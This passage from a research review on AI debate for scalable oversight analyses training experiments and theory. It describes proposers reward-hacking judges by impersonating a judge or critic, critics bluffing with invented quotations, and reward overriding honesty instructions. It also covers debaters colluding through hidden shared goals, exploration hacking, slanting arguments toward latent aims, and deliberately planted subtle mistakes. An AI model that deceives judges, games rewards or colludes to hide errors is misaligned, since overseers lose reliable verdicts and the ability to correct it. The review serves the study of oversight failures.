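| Judge reads a debate | 74.7% | Held steady |
| Answer key | 77.3% | Held roughly steady |

Debate scored 74.7, closing about 45% of the gap between the judge alone (72.6) and the answer key (77.3). The two-point improvement over the judge alone is less certain than reported. The team put the probability that debate was better at 99.87%, but it pooled three runs without a critic and four debate runs with different settings. It also treated repeated attempts at one problem as independent, which it acknowledges makes the probability too high. The answer-key figure comes from a single run.

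The drop in accuracy after the peak matters more. Developers would have no answer key for the questions debate is meant for, so they couldn't tell when to stop training. If accuracy also peaks and then falls on those questions, they will probably train past the peak.

The team tracked the judge with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts have no relation to the truth:

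(TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

TP and FP are the numbers of correct and wrong solutions the judge accepts, and TN and FN are the numbers of wrong and correct solutions it rejects. If 75 of 100 solutions are correct, and the judge accepts 70 of those and 5 of the 25 wrong ones, the coefficient is 0.73. If the proposer then learns to persuade the judge to accept 74 correct solutions and 20 wrong ones, its average reward rises from 0.75 to 0.94 while the coefficient falls to 0.34.

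Without a critic, the proposer learned to insert comments posing as the judge or a critic. About 90% of its solutions contained such impersonations 30% of the way through training, and almost all did by 60%. It also used authoritative language and declared some problems flawed. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. With a critic present, the proposer still took shortcuts and sometimes called a problem flawed, but the impersonations did not become dominant and the judge's coefficient held up for much longer.

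Kenton and colleagues tried some simpler remedies, but they failed. When the judge compared two solutions and rewarded the better one, reward hacking came faster. When the proposer had to write in short numbered steps, accuracy peaked lower and then fell sharply. In preliminary runs, allowing draws or using a critic that did not train alongside the proposer worked no better than having no critic.

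That last result conflicts with Arcadia Alignment's finding that an ordinary prompted critic is enough. The most likely explanation is that training, unlike best-of-N search, can reinforce successful tricks, so a proposer could learn whatever reliably gets past a fixed critic. This is still a guess, because the runs with fixed critics were preliminary and the best-of-N tests were small.

Tricks for fooling a judge may be easier to learn than mathematics. Kenton and colleagues found that the gap between rewards on training problems and rewards on new problems stayed smaller when the rewards came from a judge than when they came from an answer key. They suspect that a judge has much the same weaknesses on every question, whereas mathematical skills are more specific.

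This casts some doubt on a more optimistic interpretation of similar results. Reedi and colleagues compared prompts evolved to win debates with prompts evolved, in pairs, to help the judge find the truth. The gap between training and test accuracy was up to 13.94% smaller for the competitive prompts, and the researchers concluded that competition encourages reasoning that transfers to new questions. The competitive prompts' test accuracy was also at least as good, so they weren't merely tricks. But a small gap alone doesn't show whether a prompt produces good reasoning or uses a trick that works on any question.

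### Why the critic had a word limit

None of these benefits appeared until the researchers restrained the critic. In early runs without a word limit, its critiques kept getting longer, and it won on almost every problem because the judge favoured length. In their post, Kenton and colleagues report that the proposer's accuracy collapsed, a point that Wells and colleagues' runs had not reached.

Limits of 50, 100 or 150 words prevented the collapse, and peak accuracy was similar under all three. The critic then mainly pointed out steps that the proposer had in fact skipped, which the judge found convincing, and quibbled over the wording of problems, such as whether a number had to be real. At 150 words it became more aggressive, used bold text, and occasionally dominated. But a short limit also stops an honest critic from explaining a subtle mistake. Kenton and colleagues think debate training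 probably leads players to hack the judge unless something restricts them.

A weaker judge made matters worse. The team weakened the judge by preventing it from reasoning before its verdict and limiting its answers to fewer than 50 words. The critic then began to bluff, inventing quotations from the solution and accusing the proposer of misreading the problem, often in capital letters. Giving the proposer a rebuttal raised accuracy with the weak judge nearly to the level reached with the normal judge and no rebuttal, although the proposer also used many capital letters in its rebuttals. The rebuttal had made no difference with the normal judge.

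Elasky and colleagues found that rebuttals hardly changed the judge's verdicts in debates without training, but cautioned that they might still be useful during training. The weak-judge result supports that caution. A rebuttal gives the judge a reason to check an accusation, so a critic that will face a rebuttal has less to gain from making a false accusation.

An inability to recognise mistakes doesn't seem to explain the critic's bluffing. In a separate experiment, Kenton and colleagues froze the proposer and trained the critic with the answer key. The critic learned to label solutions reasonably well when it was rewarded for correct labels, but improved only slowly when it was rewarded for convincing the judge of the correct verdict. The judge's votes may have been too noisy to learn from, or the judge may have responded too little to the critic's arguments. Either way, a critic can recognise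 that a solution is wrong and still struggle to get any reward for explaining why.

### An instruction to be honest

The researchers gave most critics an instruction that conflicted with their reward. They called the critic an "Honest Broker" and told it, "Your primary duty is to the truth, not to winning at any cost." The critic was to confirm correct solutions, and misleading the judge would be a failure in its role. A second set of instructions told the critic to give the strongest evidence against the solution and never to suggest that it was correct. The critic's reward was 1 − r under both sets.

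Early in training, critics often conceded. By the end they rarely did, and critics with either set of instructions behaved the same way, including by quibbling. This happened because even a weak complaint can earn more than a concession. Suppose the judge would give a correct solution all eight votes if the critic confirmed it, and seven if the critic complained about the wording of the problem. Confirming would earn the critic 0 and complaining would earn 0.125, so training makes complaints more common even though they nearly always lose.

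Telling a debater to be honest therefore gives little assurance that it will be, if it was trained on a reward for something else. Reward also overrode the opposite instruction, when the same team told proposers to give wrong answers. Neither result shows what goals the models learned, since a habit of objecting would produce the same critiques as a goal of winning.

Because the proposer and critic share weights, these runs also taught the model that writes the solutions to disregard an instruction to be honest, at least when it plays the critic. Kenton and colleagues hope that debate will make models better aligned by catching mistakes that training would otherwise reward, so it matters whether the critic's habits carry over into the proposer's work outside mathematics. Their accuracy measure can't show this because it covers only final answers.

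### Why the two training experiments differ

Wells and colleagues saw the judge deteriorate while accuracy rose, but in the main runs of Kenton and colleagues, the judge held steady as accuracy rose. Kenton and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the difficulty of the task. They believe the model that Wells and colleagues used had almost mastered its problems before training began, at both proposing and judging solutions. They think this led the other team to handicap it artificially by limiting its private reasoning to 768 tokens. Kenton and colleagues also used more capable models and trained all of the weights.

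This explanation has some merit. When nearly every solution is correct, a critic rewarded only for rejections seldom has a real flaw to point out, so it usually has to bluff to earn its reward. When a quarter or more of the solutions are wrong, as in Kenton and colleagues' runs, looking for real mistakes is rewarded more often. The explanation also fits Elasky and colleagues' hypothesis that a critic helps only if it is better than the judge at telling correct solutions from wrong ones. Wells and colleagues found that Qwen3-30B's verdicts as judge were almost perfect at the start, so the critic could do little except make them worse.

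But Kenton and colleagues' early runs suggest that the word limit was at least as important as difficulty. On the same hard problems, with the same capable models, the critic dominated once it could write at length. The strength of the judge probably mattered too. Kenton and colleagues' judge could solve about two-thirds of the problems and reasoned step by step, and critics resorted to bluffing when the team removed that reasoning. Repeating Wells and colleagues' runs with a 100-word limit would test the effect of length. If the judge then held steady on the easy problems, difficulty would not be the main reason.

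### Asking for probabilities instead of objections

Limiting the critic's words deals with a symptom. Another approach is to redesign the game so that the second debater doesn't have to attack. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) proposes such a game to deal with a different weakness, obfuscated arguments. A dishonest debater can split a false claim into many plausible steps, at least one of which must be wrong, though neither debater can tell which. In an ordinary debate, the honest debater then loses because it knows the argument fails but can't point to the flaw.

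In prover-estimator debate, a prover breaks its claim into smaller claims, and an estimator gives each one a probability of being true. The prover must then pick a smaller claim and say whether its probability is too high or too low. The process repeats on that claim until the claims are simple enough for a person to judge.

Suppose a prover offers 100 independent steps that must all hold, and the estimator gives each a probability of 99%. The chance that all of them hold is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, so the estimator can doubt the conclusion without identifying a bad step. A dishonest prover that doesn't know where its own flaw lies can't reliably show that any of these probabilities is wrong. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an estimator with computing power comparable to the prover's can always find such probabilities, and can therefore win on average against a dishonest prover.

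As a result, some honest provers lose too, because a correct argument with 100 essential steps looks just like the dishonest one. The honest prover is guaranteed to win only if it can find a stable argument, meaning one whose conclusion doesn't depend on small changes in the probabilities of its parts. A programmer could do this by supplying many overlapping tests, so that doubts about any one of them hardly matter. Stability is hard to define, and the definition caused an error in the main theorem of an earlier version of the paper. Three additional authors found and corrected the error.

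The proof describes what happens once each player has a nearly optimal strategy, but doesn't show that training will find one. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) tried to train such players on QuALITY questions, using Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. Stronger commercial models judged the simplest claims. Guan and Hou trained the estimator to reduce its Brier score, the average squared difference between its probabilities and the truth (1 for true, 0 for false). They rewarded the prover for exposing bad estimates and for reaching correct answers.

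Neither the estimator nor the prover learned much. The estimator's scores fluctuated without steadily improving, and in a sample debate all its probabilities were close to 50%, although it had access to the story. The prover's smaller claims drifted away from the claims they were supposed to support. Its average reward stayed near or below zero, and its behaviour barely changed from the original model's. Guan and Hou match these failures to the theory's assumptions: calibrated estimates, stable arguments, players that respond well to each other, and reliable verdicts on the simplest claims.

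The evidence is too weak to support the paper's conclusion that the mismatch between the incentives and the training is structural and not merely a result of small scale. In the main set-up, the prover updated only once every five iterations, for at most 100 iterations, or about 20 updates. A prover that has hardly changed can't show where the incentives would have led it. Such a small change is also hard to reconcile with the abstract's claim that the models converged on strategies that exploit the estimator.

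The experiment shows that a proof about ideal players doesn't guarantee a usable training signal, especially for small models that can't yet split a claim into sensible parts. Guan and Hou recommend first making the verdicts on simple claims reliable, then training the estimator alone until its probabilities are accurate, and only then letting the prover compete against it.

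## Why opposed rewards may not keep debaters opposed

When Kenton and colleagues trained debaters in 2026, the critic's reward was 1 minus the proposer's, so each could gain only at the other's expense. Debaters collude when both give up chances to win in order to bring about an outcome they both want. Opposed rewards seem to rule this out, assuming that each debater cares only about its own reward.

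### The argument from zero-sum rewards

Suppose two debaters agree to hide an error from the judge. Whichever of them could win by exposing it has a reason to break the agreement. The other has nothing to offer in return for silence, because the two rewards always add up to 1. The argument requires only that each debater try to win, not that either be honest or distrust the other, so it applies equally to two copies of the same model.

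Coordination doesn't help debaters with opposed rewards either. In many games, players do better by following a shared signal, as drivers do at traffic lights. *Playing Large Games with Oracles and AI Debate* (2023) points out that in zero-sum games these coordinated equilibria are ordinary Nash equilibria, so the signal gives the players no advantage. Repeated play can produce cooperation because a player can return a favour later, but Irving and colleagues note that it doesn't change the best way to play a zero-sum debate. A debater that throws one debate in exchange for a win in the next ends up no better off than if it had competed in both.

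Brown-Cohen and colleagues define a debate protocol as successful if every equilibrium of its zero-sum game leads the first debater to answer almost all questions correctly. If only some equilibria did this, the debaters might settle on one that doesn't.

All this depends on the rewards being exactly opposed. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) warns that debaters otherwise gain incentives to collaborate, possibly at the expense of accuracy. Irving and colleagues considered rewarding both debaters when both acted honestly, but nobody has a definition of honesty that the judge could apply, and the two could tell mutually consistent lies. They also imagined a debater hacking the system so that both sides win forever, but hoped its opponent would report the attempt in order to win.

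*When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (2025) nevertheless proposes a collaborative version of debate, in which each debater aims to add information about the true answer, so both can succeed. That would be a good aim, but when nobody knows the true answer, nobody can measure how much information a debater has added. The reward would have to depend on the judge's impression, which brings back the problem of consistent lies.

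Exactly opposed rewards determine only what training reinforces. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) uses the term "inner alignment" for the further requirement that the trained model is trying to achieve the objective it was trained on. If a model trained to win against its own copy also ends up with another goal, the copy has that goal too, so the debaters' goals might not be opposed even though their rewards still are.

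### Hidden goals, blind spots and agreement

A critic can let a false answer pass for several reasons, only some of which involve a goal. For example, a proposer might claim that an experiment shows that a new training method is safe. If the experiment has a fatal flaw, the critic might still object only to the wording of the conclusion.

The critic may have seen the flaw and kept quiet because the debaters share a hidden goal of getting developers to adopt the method. Or the debaters may share a blind spot, so neither noticed the flaw. Shared blind spots are likely when both debaters are copies of one model, because they have the same gaps in their knowledge. Obfuscated arguments present a similar problem, because neither debater can find the flaw in them.

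Two models can also agree, either because the critic has checked the answer or because it is repeating what it has just read. *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* reports debaters copying each other's arguments almost word for word instead of checking them independently.

| Reason the error goes unmentioned | Could the critic identify it? | Does the critic want the false answer accepted? | Likely effect of a larger reward for exposing errors |
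|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden shared goal | Yes | Yes | Depends on how much the critic values acceptance |
| Shared blind spot | No | No | Small, unless the critic can learn to find such errors |
| Agreement without checking | Perhaps | No | Encourages checking |

These cases could produce identical transcripts but call for different remedies. A critic from another developer might not have the blind spot, and a stricter instruction to check might be enough for a critic that was only echoing. Neither remedy directly addresses a critic that has already detected the flaw but withholds it.

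### A critic that holds back

The following model illustrates how strong a shared goal would have to be to outweigh winning. The model is original to this report, not a result from the literature.

A proposer gives a false answer that both debaters want the judge to accept. The critic knows the answer is false. The judge rejects the answer with probability q if the critic exposes the error, and with a lower probability s if the critic holds back. The critic wins when the judge rejects the answer. A win is worth 1 to the critic, and acceptance of the false answer is worth λ.

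Exposing the error is then worth q + λ(1 − q) to the critic on average, and holding back is worth s + λ(1 − s). The difference in favour of holding back is

(λ − 1)(q − s).

If q = 0.8 and s = 0.3, holding back lowers the critic's expected reward from 0.8 to 0.3 and raises the chance that the judge accepts the answer from 0.2 to 0.7.

| Value of acceptance (λ) | Exposing the error | Holding back |
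|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.65 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.20 | 1.70 |

The critic does better by holding back whenever λ is greater than 1, regardless of the gap between q and s. Each point of winning probability it gives up raises acceptance by exactly one point, so only the relative value of the two matters.

A better debate protocol can therefore strengthen a critic's incentive to stay silent. If the protocol raises q to 0.95, the critic loses 0.65 instead of 0.5 by holding back, but its silence now also raises the probability that the judge accepts the answer by 0.65. A critic with λ = 2 then has more reason to stay silent than before. Raising s is safer, because the critic's silence has less effect if the judge would reject the answer 70% of the time without help. However, debate is meant for questions on which the judge is poor at finding errors unaided, so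 s is probably low for those questions.

The accuracy experiments give some evidence about q − s. In the study by Michael and colleagues, judges rejected the false answer 84% of the time when people debated, and 60% of the time when a human consultant argued for it with no opponent. If a silent critic is roughly like no critic, q − s is about 0.24. The gap could be larger in practice, because a judge who knows there is no opponent may be suspicious, while one who sees a critic raise only a trivial complaint may feel reassured.

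Those experiments give no estimate of λ, because the experimenters didn't give the two debaters a common stake in the verdict. An accuracy of 95% would be just as uninformative about λ as one of 60%. λ could also be zero on almost all questions and high on the few that bear on the debaters' goals.

The proposer also has a choice, since it could have given the true answer. Suppose a true answer would win 90% of the time, and the proposer also values acceptance of the false one at λ. If it expects the critic to expose the error, the false answer is worth 0.2 × (1 + λ), which exceeds 0.9 only when λ is above 3.5. If it expects the critic to hold back, the false answer is worth 0.7 × (1 + λ), and λ only has to be above about 0.29. When λ is between about 0.29 and 3.5, the proposer's choice depends on what it expects the critic to do, which it may be able to predict well if it is a copy of the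 critic.

### Whether training would remove the goal

Defenders of debate can reply, with good reason, that training would continually discourage a critic from sacrificing reward for a shared goal. The critic earns 0.5 more on average when it exposes the error than when it holds back, and reinforcement learning makes better-rewarded behaviour more common. Training might also remove whatever part of the model caused the sacrifice.

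The training runs of Kenton and colleagues give this reply some support, since a slightly higher reward for complaining seems to have been enough to override the critics' instruction to be honest. A reward difference of 0.5 should have a much greater effect.

But training can only reinforce exposure if the critic sometimes tries it. Suppose the critic exposes the error with probability e and otherwise holds back. Under a standard policy-gradient method, which adjusts the model in proportion to the rewards its own samples earn, the average push towards exposure is proportional to

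e(1 − e)(q − s).

With q − s at 0.5, this is 0.125 when the critic exposes the error half the time and about 0.005 when it does so 1% of the time. If the critic never exposes the error, there is no push. If training samples four critiques of each solution, a critic with e at 1% will produce at least one exposure in about 4% of those groups. That may well be enough for the critic to improve over a long run, since each success makes the next more likely. With e at one in a million, only about four groups in a million would contain an exposure, so improvement is much less likely to get started.

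Random variation in a model's output would normally lead a debater to expose its opponent some of the time, but a model might deliberately avoid doing so if it understood that training would reinforce whatever it tried successfully. Researchers call this exploration hacking. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) gives a nearly identical example, in which debaters fail to use good counterarguments in order to keep humans from learning about them.

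Buhl and colleagues sketch a safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting) for an AI research agent trained by debate. The danger is that the agent sabotages research, for instance by producing false results. One step in the argument is that training has brought the debaters close to a global equilibrium, where neither could gain much by adopting any other strategy. A plateau in rewards would be weak evidence of this, because rewards also plateau when the debaters never try the strategies that would earn more.

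The sketch therefore requires what Buhl and colleagues call an exploration guarantee, meaning evidence that the models aren't passing up substantial reward from strategies they haven't tried. In the example above, it would have to rule out the missing 0.5. One advantage is that researchers can seek this evidence without defining scheming or determining a model's goals. Buhl and colleagues don't know how to obtain a robust guarantee, and call this a major gap in their argument.

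They suggest two ways to look for unclaimed reward. One is to sample many arguments from a trusted model and estimate how much better the debater could have done. Another is to freeze one debater, train its opponent further, and see whether the frozen debater's reward falls. The second check seems less useful if the debaters share a goal, because the opponent might keep holding back during the extra training, and the frozen debater's reward would then stay the same. A trusted model without that goal would be a better comparison, if it were capable enough to find the same errors.

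A critic can also stop exposing errors without planning to. Irving and colleagues describe a possible cycle in which both debaters become honest and forget how to point out lies, then one goes back to lying and wins for a while. In this case the critic has no reason to avoid exploring, so training should eventually restore the skill.

Even after successful exploration, a critic might still value acceptance. It might learn to expose errors during training, then hold back once it believed training was over. Buhl and colleagues respond by continuing the debates and the training throughout deployment, so that the same rewards apply. They also restrict their argument to settings where serious harm would require many bad actions. Even then, they acknowledge that separate runs of the agent might coordinate because they come from the same underlying system.

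When the debaters share weights, developers can't detect collusion from the average reward across both roles. If the critic exposes the error in the example above, the proposer's expected reward is 0.2 and the critic's is 0.8. If the critic holds back, they are 0.7 and 0.3. The total is 1 in both cases, so a model that plays both roles averages 0.5 whether its two copies compete or collude. The critic's own average would be lower under collusion, but it would also fall if the proposer got better at the task. This is a problem for monitoring more than for learning, because the training algorithm credits each turn separately and can still reinforce the critic for exposing an error when it does so.

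Hubinger discusses a version of debate in which each debater can inspect the other's internal workings and win by showing the judge evidence of deception. This safeguard depends on the inspecting debater wanting to win, and with λ above 1 it might prefer to withhold that evidence too. Hubinger also sees difficulties unrelated to collusion. Training a debater to recognise deception seems to require examples of deceptive models, which developers are trying not to create. A simple ban on deception wouldn't work either, because the second debater may have to defend an answer it doesn't believe.

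### Winning while serving another aim

The λ model assumes that the critic has to lose more often to get what it wants, but sometimes a debater may not have to give up anything noticeable. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) studies a debater that wants to win and also has a second, "latent" objective. Many different arguments can win the same debate, so the debater can choose whichever best serves the latent objective.

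Their example is a debate about whether a bridge is unsafe, where the bridge is in fact unsafe and a debater can show this truthfully. If the debater also wants to suggest that neglected maintenance caused the damage, it can select true evidence that points that way. The judge reaches the correct verdict but also forms an impression about maintenance, which nobody asked it to assess.

Holland and colleagues prove a version of this for an idealised debate in which the opponent is honest and challenges inaccurate statements. If the debater departs only slightly from neutral reporting, its chance of winning stays within about 1.3 percentage points of the level set by the underlying question. These small departures can still add up to a substantial effect over a long debate. The chance of winning with neutral reporting can also differ from that level by up to 1.3 points, so slanted and neutral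 reporting differ in average reward by at most about 0.027, compared with 0.5 in the example of the silent critic. Training on wins would therefore give the debater very little incentive to choose one over the other.

Holland and colleagues argue that rewarding accurate statements as well as wins is generally insufficient, because the value of the second objective can outweigh the extra reward. They propose letting the opponent challenge a persistent slant over several rounds, even when no single statement is inaccurate enough to challenge. In their model, an unslanted debater with a true claim still wins at least 60% of the time, while one with a sufficiently large slant wins less than 1%. This requires the judge to do more checking, and the proof covers only the kind of slant they studied.

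The result concerns one debater with a private aim, so it doesn't demonstrate collusion. It is relevant to debaters with a shared goal because the remedy relies on an opponent willing to make the challenge. An opponent with the same second objective would have less reason to do so, and because the slant barely affects who wins, staying silent would barely reduce its chance of winning. The paper contains no experiments with language models, and it remains an open question how often real debates leave this much room for choice.

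### When two debaters act as one agent

The proposer's dependence on its expectations suggests that two debaters that want the same outcome might still fail to bring it about. In *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) propose a behavioural test for when several agents amount to one. A group counts as a collective agent if treating its joint actions as the rational pursuit of a goal correctly predicts what it does, including how it responds when circumstances change.

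By this standard, sharing a goal isn't enough to make two agents count as one. In one of their examples, two agents each choose 0 or 1 and receive the same payoff: 1 if both choose 0, 2 if both choose 1, and nothing if they differ. A single agent making both choices would always choose 1 for both. Two separate agents could get stuck at 0, because neither gains by switching alone. If each instead chooses assuming the other will then do what is best for both, they always reach the higher payoff and behave as one agent.

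A proposer and critic have an easier task than these two agents, because the critic sees the proposer's answer before deciding what to do, so only the proposer has to predict what the other will do. If λ is above 1 for both, the critic will not challenge a false answer. The proposer might predict wrongly and give the true answer, and then the pair would look honest despite their shared goal.

How a group combines its members' choices also affects how well it can be modeled as a single agent. Jørgensen and colleagues simulated 1,000 citizens in five countries voting on pollution levels. They then shifted the citizens' preferences and tried to predict the results by treating each country as a single agent. When countries followed the median vote, the prediction error was 89% lower than if they had assumed that nothing had changed. When a randomly chosen citizen decided for each country, the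 predictions were 9% worse than that baseline.

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a further possibility, emergent collective agency, in which a population of agents has goals or capabilities that no single member has. A hidden shared goal is simpler because each debater has it individually. If two debaters could acquire a goal that neither had alone, examining them one at a time might miss it.

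Jørgensen and colleagues name collusion in debate as a possible application of their theory, and prove one result that could be reassuring. Roughly, if the parts of a system don't adjust their behaviour to changes elsewhere in it, and the higher-level description keeps all the information those parts respond to, then they don't form a collective agent in any meaningful sense. Debaters trained by self-play are unlikely to meet the first condition, because each adapts to the rewards and to the other's arguments. The theory also describes systems that have reached equilibrium. It doesn't yet explain how two debaters might come to act as one during training, or whether rewards for winning would stop them.

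## What has been tested with debaters that share an aim

Testing whether a shared goal would outweigh winning in practice requires two debaters with something in common. In most of the main experiments from 2023 to 2025, the debaters had little in common except, in many cases, the underlying model.

| Study | Instructions or incentives for each debater | Did the debaters have a common aim? | Did anyone check for one? |
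|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues, 2023 | Defend an assigned answer, with leaderboards for the human debaters | No | None known |
| Radhakrishnan, 2023 | Defend an assigned answer, with training on the judge's scores | No, though early runs also rewarded both for well-rated text | None known |
| Khan and colleagues, 2024 | Persuade the judge that an assigned answer is correct | No | None known |
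| Kenton and colleagues, 2024 | Persuade the judge | No | None known |
| Arnesen and colleagues, 2024 | Defend an assigned answer, with training on the judge's confidence | No | None known |
| Carro and colleagues, 2025 | Convince the judge of one side | No | They recorded the models' beliefs, but not their goals |
| Rahman and colleagues, 2025 | Argue against the other debater about a claim | No | None known |
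| Reedi and colleagues, 2025 | Use a strategy selected for winning or for helping the judge | Yes, in the second group: an accurate verdict | The aim was explicit |
| *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?*, 2025, since revised | Win, reach agreement or help find the truth | Yes, in the last two groups | The aim was explicit |

According to the table, none of these studies tested a hidden shared goal, but two gave debaters a common aim. Those debaters were trying to agree or to help the judge reach the truth, so they had no goal that conflicted with the judge's.

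Carro and colleagues came closest to looking for something the debaters shared, since they recorded the models' opinions before the debates. But believing that an answer is right is different from wanting the judge to accept it.

The table covers the best-known experiments and isn't based on a systematic search of the literature, so a smaller study could still be a counterexample. The last column is the least certain because a team might have looked for collusion, found nothing and not reported the check.

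### Debaters with instructions to mislead the judge

Kenton and colleagues did the closest experiment as part of their August 2026 training runs. They tested whether a reward for winning could override instructions to mislead the judge. The debaters trained on mathematics problems with opposed rewards, as in the main runs.

The researchers told the proposer to write a convincing solution with a wrong final answer. They instructed it to solve the problem correctly in its private reasoning, then plant one subtle mistake, such as a wrong sign, and check that the mistake changed the answer. They told the critic to make the judge reach the wrong verdict, either by defending a wrong solution with invented justifications or dismissals of real errors, or by inventing a fatal flaw in a correct one. The judge received its usual instructions.

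A proposer and critic that both follow these instructions are trying to get the judge to accept a wrong answer. The judge doesn't know this, and the outcome conflicts with the critic's reward, because the critic earns nothing if all eight votes go to the proposer. That fits the definition of a hidden shared goal, but neither debater knew it had an ally. The proposer's instructions warned that the critic might look for errors, and the critic's didn't mention that the proposer was trying to be wrong.

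Kenton and colleagues gave these instructions to both debaters only in a run with the weakened judge, which couldn't reason before giving its verdict. They didn't try giving misleading instructions to the critic alone.

| Judge | Debaters with misleading instructions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Proposer, with no critic | Accuracy recovered to about its usual peak |
| Normal | Proposer, facing an ordinary critic | Accuracy recovered, and the judge held up better than without a critic |
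| Weakened | Proposer, with no critic | Accuracy rose, then reward hacking set in, more slowly than usual |
| Weakened | Proposer, facing an ordinary critic | Similar to the debate with the normal judge |
| Weakened | Proposer and critic | Peak accuracy roughly matched ordinary debate, but the judge did worse |

Accuracy started much lower than usual in these runs because the proposer followed its instruction to give wrong answers. But it did so clumsily, making unexplained leaps and sometimes revealing the instruction with remarks such as "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer". In one example from early in training, its working ruled out every case it tried, but it still gave 1,024 as the answer. The judge noticed and rejected the solution.

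By late in training, the proposer was ignoring the instruction and solving problems as an ordinary proposer would. Kenton and colleagues think this was the easier way to win. Without a critic, the proposer needed about a fifth of the training to learn to ignore the instruction. The researchers think this is why reward hacking developed more slowly with the weakened judge.

This recovery is encouraging, but it depended on the judge being able to tell correct solutions from sabotaged ones. Suppose the judge accepts 80% of correct solutions and 20% of clumsily sabotaged ones. The proposer's average reward is then 0.60 higher when it answers correctly. If the proposer could hide its sabotage well enough for the judge to accept 75% of the sabotaged solutions, the difference would be 0.05, and training would give it much less incentive to stop. The experiment shows that training can remove clumsy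 deception, which is the easiest kind to remove.

### Why the critic kept bluffing

The critic changed less than the proposer. With misleading instructions and the weakened judge, the critic kept inventing arithmetic errors and other flaws late in training, and the judge accepted these claims. The proposer still improved, as the proposer in Wells and colleagues' runs did while the judge got worse.

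The rewards offer a simpler explanation for the persistent bluffing than a shared goal that survived training. The critic's reward favours attacking every solution, while its instructions call for defending wrong solutions and attacking correct ones, so the two conflict only when the solution is wrong. If the proposer's error rate falls from 90% to 30%, so does the share of debates with this conflict. In the other 70%, the critic can both follow its instructions and seek its reward by making up a flaw. Ordinary critics also bluffed when they faced the weakened judge.

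A critic that kept defending wrong solutions at the cost of its reward would be better evidence that a shared goal had survived. Early in training, the critic sometimes conceded to plainly flawed mathematics and often missed obvious mistakes. Kenton and colleagues tracked the proposer's accuracy and the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth. Neither measure isolates what the critic did when the solution was wrong, so the results don't show how far training removed this behaviour. The high peak accuracy doesn't show this either, because once a proposer stops giving wrong answers on purpose, the critic has fewer to defend.

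Kenton and colleagues call the experiment a "relatively mild stress test" and leave tests of learned misaligned behaviour to future work. That caution is justified, because a model can stop following an instruction in its prompt without losing any goal it learned in earlier training. Their main runs had already shown that reward could override an instruction to be honest, so it isn't surprising that it could also override an instruction to be dishonest.

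In September 2026, Brown, Kirch and colleagues reported that when they instructed debaters to underperform together on one topic, accuracy on that topic recovered more slowly, but they ruled out collusion as the cause.

### Models that settle their own disagreements

Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) make cooperation part of the protocol in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*. They borrow from mediation, in which a third party helps people settle a dispute instead of ruling on it.

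Two models answer a question independently. If they disagree, each reads the other's argument and looks for the crux, the premise or step on which the disagreement depends. Each then reconsiders how confident it is, keeps its answer or adopts the other's, and writes a new argument. They stop when they agree or after five turns, and a weaker model gives the final answer. In the standard debates used for comparison, each model has to defend its first answer for all five turns.

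Jiang and colleagues used 620 difficult multiple-choice questions, many from graduate-level science, that exactly one of the two models had answered correctly. The judges were GPT-4o-mini and Gemma 3 4B. The table shows accuracy in per cent, averaged over the judges and three sets of questions.

| Pair of models | Judge alone | Better model alone | Two independent cases | Debate | Disagreement resolution |
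|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 | 19.2 | 64.4 | 59.3 | 52.2 | 56.5 |
| GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking | 19.9 | 64.9 | 54.6 | 46.3 | 67.6 |
| Average | 19.6 | 64.6 | 57.0 | 49.2 | 62.1 |

Disagreement resolution beat debate by 12.9 percentage points, but debate was a weak baseline. One of the two answers was always right, so choosing between them at random would have scored 50%, and debate did no better. Always taking the answer of the model that was stronger overall would have scored 64.6%, more than disagreement resolution did. Cooperation improved on the stronger model only for the second pair. For the first pair, the judge did better when it read the two cases without any discussion between the models.

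The protocol also leaves the judge very little to do. Let t be the probability that the models agree on the right answer, d the probability that they still disagree at the end, and q the probability that the judge picks the right side of a disagreement. If the judge accepts whatever the models agree on, its accuracy is

t + dq.

In the debates the models never agree, so accuracy equals q. In disagreement resolution they agreed at least 96% of the time, so d was at most 0.04 and accuracy depended almost entirely on t. The judge, GPT-4o-mini, accepted the agreed answer in 605 of 607 cases. Since overall accuracy was 62.1%, the models must have agreed on a wrong answer about a third of the time, and the judge almost never rejected it.

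A model's agreement was also weak evidence that it had checked anything. GPT-4o adopted the other model's answer in 86% of its recorded decisions (50% from wrong to right, 36% from right to wrong). Jiang and colleagues describe it as volatile whichever answer it held, so the pair's results depended mainly on Claude.

With the first pair of models, the advantage over debate also depended on a weak judge. Disagreement resolution was 6.3 points better than debate with the weakest judges, but 2.8 to 3.7 points worse with stronger ones. Jiang and colleagues suggest that a strong judge can learn something from the conflict itself. If so, replacing debate with negotiation deprives that judge of useful information.

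### Competing, agreeing and informing

*When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* compares debaters with three different aims. Some had to win, some had to reach agreement, and some had to supply whatever the other had missed. Debaters in the last group still defended opposite answers, but were instructed to accept valid points, test both sides' claims and name a possible weakness in their own case. The judge's instructions described an ordinary debate.

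The task was to decide whether a response written by GPT-4 contained an error. The team scored the judge by F2, which gives more weight to catching errors than to avoiding false alarms. If P is the share of flagged responses that really contain errors, and R is the share of erroneous responses that the judge flags, then

F2 = 5PR / (4P + R).

The figures below are averages over ten repetitions, on a scale of 0 to 100. The first model in each pair also served as the judge.

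| Pair of models | Better model alone | Told to win | Told to agree | Told to inform |
|---|---|---|---|---|
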